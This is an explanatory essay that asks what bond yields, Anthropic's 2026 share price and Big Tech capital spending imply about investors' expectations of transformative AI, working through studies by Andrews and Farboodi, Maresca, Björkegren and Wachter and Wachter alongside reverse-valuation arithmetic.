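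Comparing bonds of different lengths avoids part of the baseline problem. If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI arriving within ten years, and no chance of it arriving later, that would add 6.9 points to the ten-year yield but only 2.3 to the 30-year yield. Both yields were 1.6% at the end of 2022, so investors did not hold that belief unless the two baselines differed by more than four points. This supports the claim in the essay by Chow and colleagues that markets were clearly rejecting timelines of less than ten years. But a constant yearly chance of arrival would raise both yields equally, so it could not be detected this way.

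Chow and colleagues also calculated the yield implied by a forecast. They used one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who extrapolated trends in computing power and by 2022 put the median date for transformative AI at 2040. By the formula above, a 50% chance within 18 years adds 3.9 points to the yield on an 18-year bond, so the baseline would have had to be below −2% to match the actual yield of 1.6%. Their own, more detailed model also gave real rates well above those of the time. If both the forecast and the model were right, investors who believed the forecast could profit by betting on higher rates.

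### How transformative AI could lower rates

The calculations so far assume that a dollar will be worth less to bondholders if transformative AI arrives. Several economists have described scenarios in which it would be worth as much or more.

Growth can bring new and better goods as well as more of the same ones. Nicholas Decker, whose objection Marginal Revolution posted, gives the example of televisions, which have become both cheaper and much better. If AI improves what a dollar buys, a dollar may be more useful in the future than today, and people would want to save more. A 50-year-old who expects doctors to sell a treatment in 2045 that adds 20 healthy years of life has a strong reason to save for it, even if she also expects to be richer by then.

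Chow and colleagues accept the logic, citing the economist Philip Trammell, who showed that a steady supply of new goods can keep extra money valuable however rich people become. In that case, real rates would not respond to the prospect of AI that goes well. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume relative to others, because a boom that enriches everyone equally would not change that. Neither argument applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates.

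These results show only what is possible, and how much they matter depends on how many such goods there would be. One expensive treatment would not be enough. For the interest rate to stay the same with 30% annual growth, new goods would have to keep an extra dollar as useful to someone 14 times richer after a decade as it was before. I would not rule this out for medicine, but it seems much less likely across a household's whole budget. It is easier to believe that new goods would cancel part of the effect, which would make a given yield consistent with a higher probability of transformative AI.

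Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published two models of how people would save if they expected AI to replace most human labour, with opposite results for interest rates. In the first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, because their wealth at that point determines how much of the future AI labour they control. The race is a prisoner's dilemma because each household gains by saving more than the others, but nobody's share grows if they all save more. In the baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, according to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*.

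The rush to save appears to raise interest rates because households are saving to secure a claim on future AI. They accept a low income from productive capital because owning it also gives them that claim. If a loan carries no such claim, anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives the claim up, and will do so only at a high interest rate. Rates therefore rise years before AI affects growth, so an observer who used the simple formula would read the rise as a forecast of the future economy's size, when it reflects competition for shares of that economy.

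In Maresca's second model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The premium investors earn on shares grows from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Many people in the model live on their wages and cannot buy risky assets. They expect AI to take their income, so they save whatever they can in safe assets, and their demand drives the safe rate down.

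With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, growth of 11% should give a real rate of 12%. But the growth that matters is growth in the bond buyer's own consumption. If she expects hers to shrink by 1% a year, the same formula gives a rate of zero, however fast the economy grows. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on whether the people who set bond prices expect to share in the gains. Households in the first model can buy a stake in AI and compete to do so, while workers in the second can't buy one. According to Blockworks, Maresca says that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

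Chow and colleagues anticipated the objection about inequality. They argue that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if a small elite expected to become extremely rich, its wish to spend early would dominate the bond market. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. This second point is weaker against Maresca, whose model needs growth of only 11%.

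The main disagreement is over whether the safe rate could stay near zero. If safe assets pay almost nothing and shares earn 20 points more, shareholders have a strong incentive to borrow from the frightened workers and buy more shares, which would push the safe rate back up. The rate would stay near zero only if something held shareholders back, such as limits on how much they can borrow or a fear of large losses. How much weight the second model deserves depends on how strong those limits are in practice, which is an empirical question.

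Rates could also fall without any workers becoming poorer. Andrews and Farboodi describe a model by Ricardo Caballero in which the gains from an AI boom go mostly to wealthy households, who save a larger share of their wealth as it grows. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, which supports high share prices and more investment in AI. The Minneapolis Fed suggests that US households could be influenced by both optimism about future income, which raises rates, and worry about jobs.

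Long-term yields are a poor test of the second Maresca model, because in it they fall only slightly even if AI spreads quickly. A 30-year real yield of 2.75% therefore does not refute it. The premium on shares is a better test, since it more than triples in the model. The Federal Reserve puts the actual premium near the bottom of its historical range. Unless the premium would widen only once AI arrived, this suggests that investors are not yet pricing in a future in which shareholders get rich and frightened workers rush to buy government bonds.

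## What do bond yields do when new AI models are released?

Changes in bond yields over a few weeks are easier to interpret than the level of yields, because we don't have to guess the baseline. The slow forces that shift the baseline matter little in that time, so if yields move whenever an AI lab releases a new model, news about AI is a plausible cause. Andrews and Farboodi built their study on this idea.

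The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its flagship model. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four labs because their models ranked near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard of language models, more consistently than any others'. For each date they tracked yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on TIPS from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after, and again with 30 days on each side. The wide windows allow for leaks, since outsiders sometimes get early access. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

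Bond yields fell around the releases of new AI models, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower about six weeks after it. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a single payment due in 30 years by about 3%, which is a lot for news with no direct connection to government bonds.

The releases came so close together that their windows overlap. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, including three within seven days in November. Thirty separate windows of 31 trading days would take 930 days, but the whole period has only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the releases whose windows include that day. They call this an imperfect solution, because it fully solves the problem only if every release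 affects yields in the same way.

### Could it be chance?

Yields often move by 0.1 points in a few weeks for reasons unrelated to AI, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often 30 arbitrary dates would show a similar fall. In this *permutation test*, they drew 5,000 random lists of trading days, each with the same number of days per year as the real list, and counted how often yields moved as much around the fake releases as around the real ones. The test assumes that labs time their releases at random within a year, so it ignores the possibility that one lab's release prompts another's.

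The *time-shift test* keeps the real spacing of the releases, so it allows for clusters. Andrews and Farboodi slid the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that each release lined up with yields from some other time, and measured the movement again. The test assumes that yields behaved the same way throughout, which is doubtful because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply and later cut them during those years. It also needs 199 trading days of later data, so it leaves out every release after 7 July 2025.

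Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a movement at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect on yields. Testing many maturities makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi also calculated a single corrected p-value for each test and window. The last two rows of the table split the releases by whether they were good or bad news about AI progress, as explained below.

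| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the AI forecast closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed the AI forecast back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the full set of 30 releases, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Andrews and Farboodi note that a reader who wants one number per test can double the smaller of its two p-values, which gives 0.078 by permutation and 0.16 by time shift. This is fragile evidence that releases in general move yields, but it isn't evidence that they don't, because 30 events are few and the time-shift test uses even fewer.

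Andrews and Farboodi find that bond yields still fall after good-news releases whichever one, two or three dates they drop, including 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude 1. But dropping certain pairs or trios makes the fall statistically insignificant. At long maturities, the fall is still significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when the fake dates come only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

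The choice of release dates depends on judgement, and a few dates can determine whether a result is significant. The September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 for five labs, including China's DeepSeek. It reported median changes in yields and did not split them by type of news. It dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, while the new version dates it to 15 May. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) correct the new version's date for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, the date used in the old version.

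In the 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields moved no more than usual around releases, but fell more often than chance would suggest. They had expected larger moves than usual, in either direction.

Christensen and Rudebusch used much narrower three-day windows, which leave less room for unrelated news. They studied the *neutral rate*, the short-term real interest rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. Around 26 releases, four estimates of this rate each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, although all four had risen by about a point since 2020 or 2021. PIMCO, an asset manager, found that a market measure of future real rates fell by a total of about one point on 43 release days, but rose by about one point over the whole period since January 2023.

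These studies agree on the direction, but they share most of their dates, so they are not independent confirmations. Christensen and Rudebusch find a fall of about 0.01 points per release and PIMCO finds about 0.02, both much smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's. Differences in the rates measured and leaks before each release may each explain part of the gap. But some of the fall in the wider windows may have nothing to do with the releases.

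### Good news about AI, lower yields

To judge whether a release was good or bad news about AI progress, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. More than 1,900 people have answered its question about when a general AI system will appear. To count, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The median forecast date moved earlier in the weeks around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

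Yields fell around the 17 good-news releases, but their movements around the 13 others were small and not significant. In the 15-day windows, yields fell more when forecasters brought their forecast date forward by more (corrected p = 0.003), but this link was not significant in the 30-day windows.

Yields fell when AI seemed to be advancing faster than forecasters had thought. This is a puzzle for the simple theory, in which savers who expect rapid growth or extinction demand higher interest rates. Under that theory, yields should fall when a release disappoints investors who had expected transformative AI.

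It is also odd that yields did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases were not really bad news. Another Metaculus question asks whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, and the average answer rose by 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and by 1.3 around the 17 others. But these increases come almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, because the answer has been above 95% since autumn 2023, so the suggestion does little to explain the releases of 2024 and 2025.

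Andrews and Farboodi also calculated what investors would have to believe if one representative consumer set bond prices. They used *forward rates*, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for loans that start in the future, here ten years from now. Greater uncertainty about growth would lower the most distant forward rates the most, because its effects compound over time. Instead, the rates fell about equally at every distance they studied, which points to a change in expected growth or in the chance of extinction or limitless plenty.

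Yields fell by about 0.098 points per release. With relative risk aversion of 2, each point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. To explain the fall, investors would have to lower their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points after each release, or lower the yearly probability they give to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The 2025 version estimated a 0.208-point fall in that probability, so the estimate more than halved when the sample and method changed.

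Over 30 releases, the new figures add up to a drop of 1.47 points in expected yearly growth or 2.93 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. If investors had started by expecting growth of 2%, they would now expect AI to remove nearly three-quarters of it. The probability reading is no easier to believe. A yearly probability of 2.93% means a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years. Unless news between releases kept pushing the probability back up, investors must have put the yearly figure at 2.93% or higher before ChatGPT came out. That belief would have added about three points to long-term real yields, but the 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

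Andrews and Farboodi have other evidence that a falling chance of an extreme outcome cannot be the whole explanation. Such a change would not affect the ratio between the prices of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, but long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to TIPS around releases. This suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

### Open and closed models

Most of the models in the 2025 version were *closed-weight*, meaning that the lab keeps the parameters secret and sells access to the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, modify it and run it on their own computers. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the analysis with 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, adding models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

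Yields on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. The evidence is stronger for the fall (p-values of 0.01 or below) than for the rise (0.04 to 0.08). When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

This difference between open and closed releases makes it hard to believe that bond investors were reacting only to the pace of AI progress, because the two kinds of model use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both. Investors may care more about who gains from a model. The profits from a closed model go mostly to its owner, while an open one could benefit many firms, which might borrow to build on it and so push yields up. Björkegren mentions explanations of this kind but does not test them.

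The rise around open releases may also be partly an artifact of his method. His 47 windows add up to about twice the length of the period, and he measured yields against their trend. When nearly every day falls in some window, a fall around closed releases can show up partly as a rise around open ones.

Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yield changes between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back. Andrews and Farboodi did find a difference, but Björkegren's comparison pooled open and closed releases. Among closed releases alone, he found that yields fell more when the date had moved closer, but the estimates are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

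### Why might yields fall on good news?

The simple model's explanation, that investors expect AI to make the average person poorer, requires implausibly large changes in belief. It is more plausible that only bond buyers expect to lose, like the workers in Maresca's second model. PIMCO similarly suggests that households are saving more because they fear for their jobs.

This would explain why yields, including TIPS yields, fall on good news. It could also explain Björkegren's contrast if people expect closed models to concentrate the gains. But if investors learned from each release that shareholders would gain at workers' expense, share prices would probably react, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or Nvidia.

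**Better government finances.** In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that anyone who owns Treasury bonds is betting on growth. Tax revenue grows slightly faster than GDP because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets, while much government spending depends on people's ages and on inflation. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, so good news about AI should make the government a safer borrower.

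They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. In the 2025 version, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around the releases. Investors would need to raise their growth forecasts by only a little over 0.01 points per release to produce that fall, which is much easier to believe than the change the simple model requires.

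However, investors' past behaviour suggests a much weaker effect. In *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates*, Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues (2026) used the Georgia Senate runoff of January 2021 as a natural experiment because it changed how much government borrowing investors expected. For each percentage-point rise in the expected ratio of debt to GDP, the neutral rate rose by 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, and the ten-year *term premium*, the extra yield for tying up money for a decade, rose by 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points.

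If growth were 0.1 points a year higher, GDP would be about 1% larger after a decade, and the debt would be about $388 billion smaller if we reverse the CBO's estimate for slower growth. Together these would lower the debt ratio by about two points, which would reduce yields by 0.06 to 0.1 points under the earlier estimates. But Kung and colleagues also assume that in the long run real interest rates rise one-for-one with growth, which would add 0.1 points. The two effects roughly cancel, so better government finances could explain why yields don't rise on good news, but probably not why they fall.

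The other evidence for the fiscal explanation is mixed. Lower expected inflation and a smaller term premium both fit it, and PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to the term premium. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around releases. Growth from open models would also raise tax revenue, so the fiscal explanation cannot account for the rise in yields that Björkegren found around the release of these models.

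Congress could also give the money away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which followed the surpluses of the late 1990s. Mass unemployment would be expensive too. *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (Axios, 2026) reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale in which the national debt levels off as a share of the economy in the most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

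**More saving by the wealthy.** Yields could also fall because the wealthy save more as AI makes them richer, as in the January 2026 version of Ricardo Caballero's model, *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*. Like the fear of losing out, this could explain Björkegren's contrast if closed models make a few owners much richer. But this explanation requires wealth to rise, and share prices did not rise unusually around releases.

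Caballero's July 2026 revision fits the evidence less well. In it, interest rates rise during the investment boom and end up lower once the economy has built a large stock of AI capital. A 30-year bond covers both periods, so its yield could move either way. Short-term yields should probably rise on good news about AI, yet Andrews and Farboodi found that two-year and five-year yields fell.

The falls in yields may be a coincidence unrelated to AI. That would fit with share prices barely moving and with yields rising around open releases. Coincidence is a less plausible explanation for the good-news releases, whose corrected p-values are below 0.05 in three of four cases. But Andrews and Farboodi could reasonably have chosen other dates, windows and forecasts, and their correction covers only the number of maturities. Yields probably did fall by more than usual around closed releases, but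 the evidence that the releases caused it is weak, and no single explanation fits all the findings well.

### Why the falls don't give a date

Studies of release dates also miss gradual effects. Treasury yields were higher in June 2026 than at the start of the year, partly because of a wave of bond issues, according to Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). By September long-term yields were at multiyear highs, though MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) doubts that AI borrowing explains much of this. If AI borrowing raises yields by more than the releases lower them, AI raises yields overall, the opposite of what these studies found.

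The studies measure only changes in investors' beliefs, but estimating when investors expect transformative AI also requires the level of those beliefs. Suppose that some investors lower their yearly probability of an extreme outcome from 3% to 2.9%, and others lower theirs from 0.2% to 0.1%. Both changes reduce long-term yields by 0.1 percentage points. But the first group now sees an even chance of an extreme outcome within 24 years, and the second within nearly 700 years.

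Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell at every maturity around good-news releases, and fell most at the shortest maturities. They found no break between maturities that could in principle indicate when investors expect AI to start changing the economy. If investors expected this to happen in 2035, for example, a release would move interest rates for the years after 2035 and leave earlier ones mostly alone.

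## What future do AI share prices and capital spending imply?

Bond yields reflect beliefs about AI only indirectly, but a share in an AI lab is a claim on the lab's profits. Investors could first buy one on a public exchange on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes Anthropic as the first firm to go public whose whole business is frontier AI. Google and SpaceX also build frontier models, but their share prices depend on search and rockets too.

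### Working back from a share price

An ordinary valuation starts with a forecast of profits and ends with a price. A *reverse valuation* starts with the price and solves for the profits that would justify it. If a firm pays its shareholders nothing for N years, and investors then value it at some multiple of its yearly profit,

value today × (1 + required return)^N = final multiple × profit in year N

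The required return is the interest rate plus the risk premium. The revenue the firm needs is the profit divided by the profit margin, which is profit as a share of revenue.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the firm at about $1.5 trillion. If investors require a 12% annual return, the firm must be worth $2.64 trillion by late 2031. If its shares then sell for 25 times its annual profit, and it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, it needs a profit of $106 billion on revenue of $423 billion.

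Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at a yearly rate, according to its filing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue would have to grow by 44% a year to reach $423 billion in five years. It grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, down sharply from 144% in the second. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic's Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that some prospective investors expected the slowdown to limit the price.

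The 25% margin is a guess about a business that does not exist yet. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after paying $5.0 billion for computing on expensive short-term terms and booking a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. (Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months mostly reflects how it accounts for convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.)

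The required revenue depends heavily on these guesses. It rises to $705 billion with a 15% margin and falls to $264 billion with a 40% margin. If investors require a return of only 8% a year, accept 35 times profit at the end and expect a 40% margin, Anthropic needs $157 billion, or growth of 18% a year. If they require 16% and expect a multiple of 15 and a margin of 15%, it needs $1.4 trillion. PitchBook (2026) did a similar calculation for Anthropic's earlier private valuation of $965 billion and concluded that it required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. Scaled up to a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be roughly $540 billion to $700 billion, so PitchBook's assumptions are harsher than the ones used here.

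Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It raised another $91.6 billion from the public and $26.0 billion from seven chip and cloud companies, some of which are also its suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). The calculation assumes that Anthropic spends this cash on reaching the 2031 revenue, because it has promised to spend far more than that on computing. If it kept all the cash, the required revenue would fall by about a sixth.

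Even the number of shares is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found about 13.1 billion shares in the filing, worth $1.09 trillion at $83, and another 2.8 billion that staff could receive through options and stock awards. The reported $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing corresponds to about 18 billion shares, so it must include still more. A wide count suits a reverse valuation, because everyone who ends up with a share gets part of the profit. But news reports mix the narrow and wide counts. Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) put the firm's market value at $1.57 trillion on 3 December. The share price had risen by 44% since the listing, but comparing this value with the earlier $1.5 trillion would suggest that the firm's value had barely changed.

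$423 billion is about 1.3% of US GDP. A firm of that size would be enormous, but its revenue alone would not make economic growth look unusual. Customers presumably gain more from Claude than they pay for it, but the share price does not show how much more.

### Two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 but closed at $81.91 on 24 November, below the $83 offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They fell to $73.85 that week, then reached $119.90 on 3 December. The next day they were about 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*).

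| Share price | Value with 18 billion shares | Revenue needed in 2031 | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85, the low | $1.33 trillion | $376 billion | 41% |
| $83, the offer price | $1.50 trillion | $423 billion | 44% |
| $119.90, on 3 December | $2.17 trillion | $611 billion | 55% |

If the assumptions are held fixed, investors raised their forecast of Anthropic's 2031 revenue by $235 billion in little more than a week. It is hard to find news that justifies this. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported no clear cause for the fall on 24 November. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported that the shares gained 16% on 30 November, during a debate about the firm's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. Such a slowdown would, if anything, seem to postpone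 the profits.

A change in the expected date doesn't explain the move either. If Anthropic reached the same final value one year sooner, its shares would be worth 12% more today. For the date alone to account for a 62% rise, investors would have had to start expecting by the summer of 2027 the business they had previously expected in 2031. If only the required return had changed, it would have had to fall from 12% to below 2%.

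A small change in the chance of an extreme outcome explains the change in price better. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1 trillion today if AI develops in an ordinary way, and $10 trillion if AI transforms the economy and Anthropic takes a large part of the gains. The low price then implies a 4% probability of the second future, and the price on 3 December implies 13%. If a dollar would be worth half as much to investors in the transformed economy, the probabilities are 7% and 23%. These probabilities depend on the $10 trillion, which I made up, so they are not a reliable forecast for researchers on AI timelines. With $30 trillion instead, and a dollar worth the same in both futures, the probabilities are 1% and 4%.

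Some of the movement probably had little to do with the future of AI. The public offering covered only 1.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly 13 billion shares. If existing owners could not yet sell, as is usual after a listing, a small group of buyers set the price for the whole firm. Anthropic's shares were also about to join the Nasdaq 100, and *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested this could push the price up further. Funds that track the index have to buy its members regardless of the companies' prospects.

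Both the fall and the recovery are therefore weak evidence. A reverse valuation infers a future from a price, so any noise in the price carries over into the inferred future.

### What capital spending implies

Firms' spending on data centres and chips is a steadier signal than the price of a newly listed share. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) apply the reverse method to the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify what the firms are building, rather than what profits would justify a share price.

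The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. They were forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The total for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion.

The model assumes that a firm keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth just breaks even. If the firm requires a return of 15% a year and equipment loses 25% of its value each year, that last dollar's worth must earn 40 cents a year. Each extra chip earns less than the one before. If AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, the firm can own 2.7 times as much equipment before the last dollar's earnings fall back to 40 cents, so the amount of equipment it wants grows in proportion to productivity.

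Wachter and Wachter assume that spending in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out. The stock was then $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. Call this stock K, total spending over the four years I, the yearly rate of wear d, and the rise in productivity B. In the first year firms buy enough to bring the stock up to B × K, and in the next three years they replace what wears out. Adding up the four years and solving for B gives

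B = (I/K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The required return drops out of the calculation because it is the same before and after the boom. This is an advantage over using a share price, which depends heavily on the required return.

But the result depends on other inputs. If equipment lasts six years instead of four, the factor falls to 2.3. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI, such as spending on Amazon's warehouses, and the firms kept that spending up, the factor for the AI half rises to 4.4. The formula also puts all the catch-up in the first year, whereas actual spending has accelerated. In Wachter and Wachter's slides, moving the catch-up to the end of the period raises the factor to between 3.4 and 5.0.

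The estimate for 2027 makes up more than two-fifths of the total, and no firm had given formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter based Amazon's figure partly on its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, and money from suppliers helps AI labs pay for such contracts.

### From 2.7 to a range of futures

In this model, AI was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so the 2.7-fold rise adds about 5 points to US GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that in each of 2028 and 2029 there is a 50% chance that another boom of the same size will arrive the following year, which gives three scenarios.

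| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is about 26%. The highest figure assumes firms have had time to install all the equipment they want. The paper's introduction gives about 40% for the same scenario.

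Only the first row comes from what firms spend. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. They support it with surveys of AI researchers and with Metaculus, where the median date for artificial general intelligence was about 2028 when they checked in March. The 20% and the 58% therefore depend partly on forecasts as well as investment data, so comparing them with forecasters' timelines is not an independent check.

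The moderate scenario adds 0.8 points a year to growth. That is much more than the economist Daron Acemoglu expects (about 0.7% in total over ten years), but it would be hard to call transformative. Capital spending is evidence that managers expect AI to be a very large industry, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they expect anything beyond that.

Spending in 2028 will test the assumption about further booms. If there is a 50% chance of another boom, firms in the model should want to invest about $1.7 trillion that year, before they know whether it will come. If spending instead falls back towards the level needed to replace existing capital, managers probably don't see such a chance.

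Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the yearly chance of a boom after 2030. The S&P 500 pays dividends of about 1% of its price. If investors require a return of 8% (a 2.7% real interest rate plus a 5% premium, rounded up), dividends must grow by 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a boom gives that growth in the AI sector. This is the weakest step in the paper. Dividends leave out share buybacks, and the 5% premium is hard to reconcile with the unusually low one the Federal Reserve reports. With a 2% premium, the required growth drops to 3.6% and the yearly chance to about 2%, and even that assumes no ordinary growth.

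### Do firms invest only if they expect to break even?

The inference depends on this assumption, which can fail in both directions. If managers expect to earn more than they need, they must believe in a boom larger than 2.7, so the figure is a lower bound on what they believe. If they are too optimistic, as telecom firms were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, it is an upper bound on the actual boom. Wachter and Wachter describe the figure in both ways, and the descriptions are compatible.

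Firms can also overbuild even when each one's decision is reasonable. Suppose five firms each believe they have a 40% chance of winning most of the market. Each can expect to break even, but the chances add up to 200%, so together they build about twice as much as the market will need. If only half of the $2,452 billion were justified, the formula would give a factor of 1.6. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem and check for it by running the formula for each firm as if it would be the only survivor. The factor is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, with the others in between. This shows that each firm needs a large boom for its spending to pay off, but it doesn't show that the boom could pay off for all of them.

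Based on the figures in their slides, AI-sector output has to rise from about $0.7 trillion a year to $2.0 trillion for the investment to break even in the moderate scenario. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $50 billion. This comparison is rough because the sector in the model also includes cloud services, advertising and everything else the five firms do. Still, customers outside these firms would have to spend many times what they now pay the two leading labs.

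In this model, investors can expect booms without bond yields clearly showing it. With risk aversion of 3 and AI making up nearly the whole economy, the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. The premium on shares rises by about 3 points, because shares pay best in a boom, when people need money least. But as with Maresca's second model, today's low premium suggests that investors don't yet fully expect such booms.

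### Why AI shares can be expensive without transformative AI

Fast growth adds more to a firm's value than slow growth takes away, so uncertainty about growth can raise the value. Suppose investors think Anthropic's revenue is equally likely to grow by 20% or 60% a year for five years, an average of 40%. Revenue would multiply by 2.5 or 10.5, for an average of 6.5. Certain growth of 44% would multiply it by 6.2, so investors who expect less growth on average, but are less sure of it, would pay slightly more for the firm.

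Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi applied this idea to the dot-com boom in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006). They found that the uncertainty about future profits needed to explain the Nasdaq's peak was high but plausible, and that uncertainty raises prices most when the risk premium is low. The premium is low now, so a high price for an AI share may reflect ignorance about AI as much as optimism. The revenue that a reverse valuation produces is an average, pulled up by a few futures with very high revenue. In the example, the average is a multiple of 6.5, but no investor expects anything close to that. People who forecast AI timelines usually give a median date, which a price like this can't provide.

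*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how share prices can fall even when a new technology succeeds. While the technology is small, its risks affect only a few firms, and investors can avoid them by holding many different shares. If the whole economy adopts it, everyone bears the risk, so investors demand a higher premium, which can lower share prices. Pástor and Veronesi found support for this pattern in the spread of American railroads before 1861 and of the internet. By this logic, a crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that AI had failed.

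Chen's explanation is that AI shares insure their holders against AI. This insurance can raise share prices substantially. Suppose a share will be worth $100 in an ordinary future and $300 after a singularity, which has a probability of 5%. Ignoring interest, the share is worth $110 to an investor who values money equally in both futures. But suppose the singularity would halve her consumption. With risk aversion of 2, she would value a dollar four times as much after the singularity as in the ordinary future, and she would pay $135 for the share. An observer who ignored the insurance would conclude from this price that she put the probability of a singularity at 17%.

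Chen's mechanism requires that the people who set share prices expect to lose from AI overall. Most shares belong to wealthy people, who would probably gain from a boom in profits, so for them the adjustment works the other way, as in Wachter and Wachter's model. People who live on a salary have more reason to want the insurance that AI shares offer, but less money to buy it. The mechanism is possible, and it could matter more if highly paid professionals came to fear for their jobs, but nobody has shown that it explains much of the price of AI shares today.

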